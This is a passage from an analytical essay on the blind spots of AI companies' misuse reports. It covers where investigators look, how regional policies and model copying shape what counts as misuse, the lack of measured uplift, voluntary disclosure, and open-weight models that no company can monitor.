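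Investigators' findings also depend on where they look. Anthropic gets leads from automated detection, its enforcement staff, outside partners and public information, according to its *Threat Intelligence* page. Partners in government and industry are likely to send tips about foreign spies and known gangs, but they are less likely to know about a lone beginner or a skilled person who has given nobody reason for suspicion. The search that found 35 research efforts covered only institutions linked to adversarial states. Without a similar search of other universities and laboratories, nobody can say whether the institutions linked to those states do more worrying research than others.

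Each company also decides what counts as misuse, which affects who appears in the record. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, Russia or Iran, so a scientist there breaks its rules by using it at all. It banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases for violating its regional policy. A scientist in Boston could have done the same research with the same help and never appeared in the report. Anthropic's policy of January 2026 would have let a US military analyst do the same work on Chinese weapons that the Chinese writer did on American microwave weapons. So many of the cases involve rivals of the United States partly because the rules exclude them.

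Anthropic's report counts copying Claude as misuse, alongside weapons and surveillance. It accuses seven Chinese developers, including Alibaba and Moonshot, of secretly using Claude's answers to train their own models. There is a safety argument for including copying, since a copied model may gain dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards. But copying also hurts Anthropic's business, and a neutral body might give it less prominence in a definition of misuse.

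A company sees only what happens on its own models, and often only part of that. OpenAI can't follow a task once its users take it to another company's model. Anthropic can see someone plan a propaganda campaign but relies on other people's research to learn whether anyone believed it. Anthropic is also often unsure who it has caught. For example, it has low confidence in its judgement that the person recruiting Uyghurs was a contractor and not a Chinese security officer.

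The reports don't measure uplift as a trial would. Anthropic says it considers how much faster, wider and deeper an attacker can work with AI, but it has no comparison group of attackers without AI. It is therefore making an informed estimate when it says that one person did the work of a team, or that its weak models gave a bird flu researcher little help.

Publication is also voluntary. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, welcomed Anthropic's openness but noted, in remarks quoted by Gounder, that no US policy requires developers to assess their models for biological risks at the level of national security. A company that looks less carefully, or keeps its findings to itself, will seem to have fewer dangerous users than Anthropic.

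The largest gap in the evidence is the use of open-weight models, which no company can monitor. The attackers missed as a result probably include both very capable ones, who can afford the hardware and have secrets to protect, and small ones whom commercial models have refused. The Chinese researcher who planned attacks on air defences was already running a private model alongside Claude. In November 2025 Google acknowledged that it had no direct way to stop attackers from developing their own AI tools. Mali's surveillance system also runs on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant who built it. Anthropic can no longer see what the intelligence service does with it.
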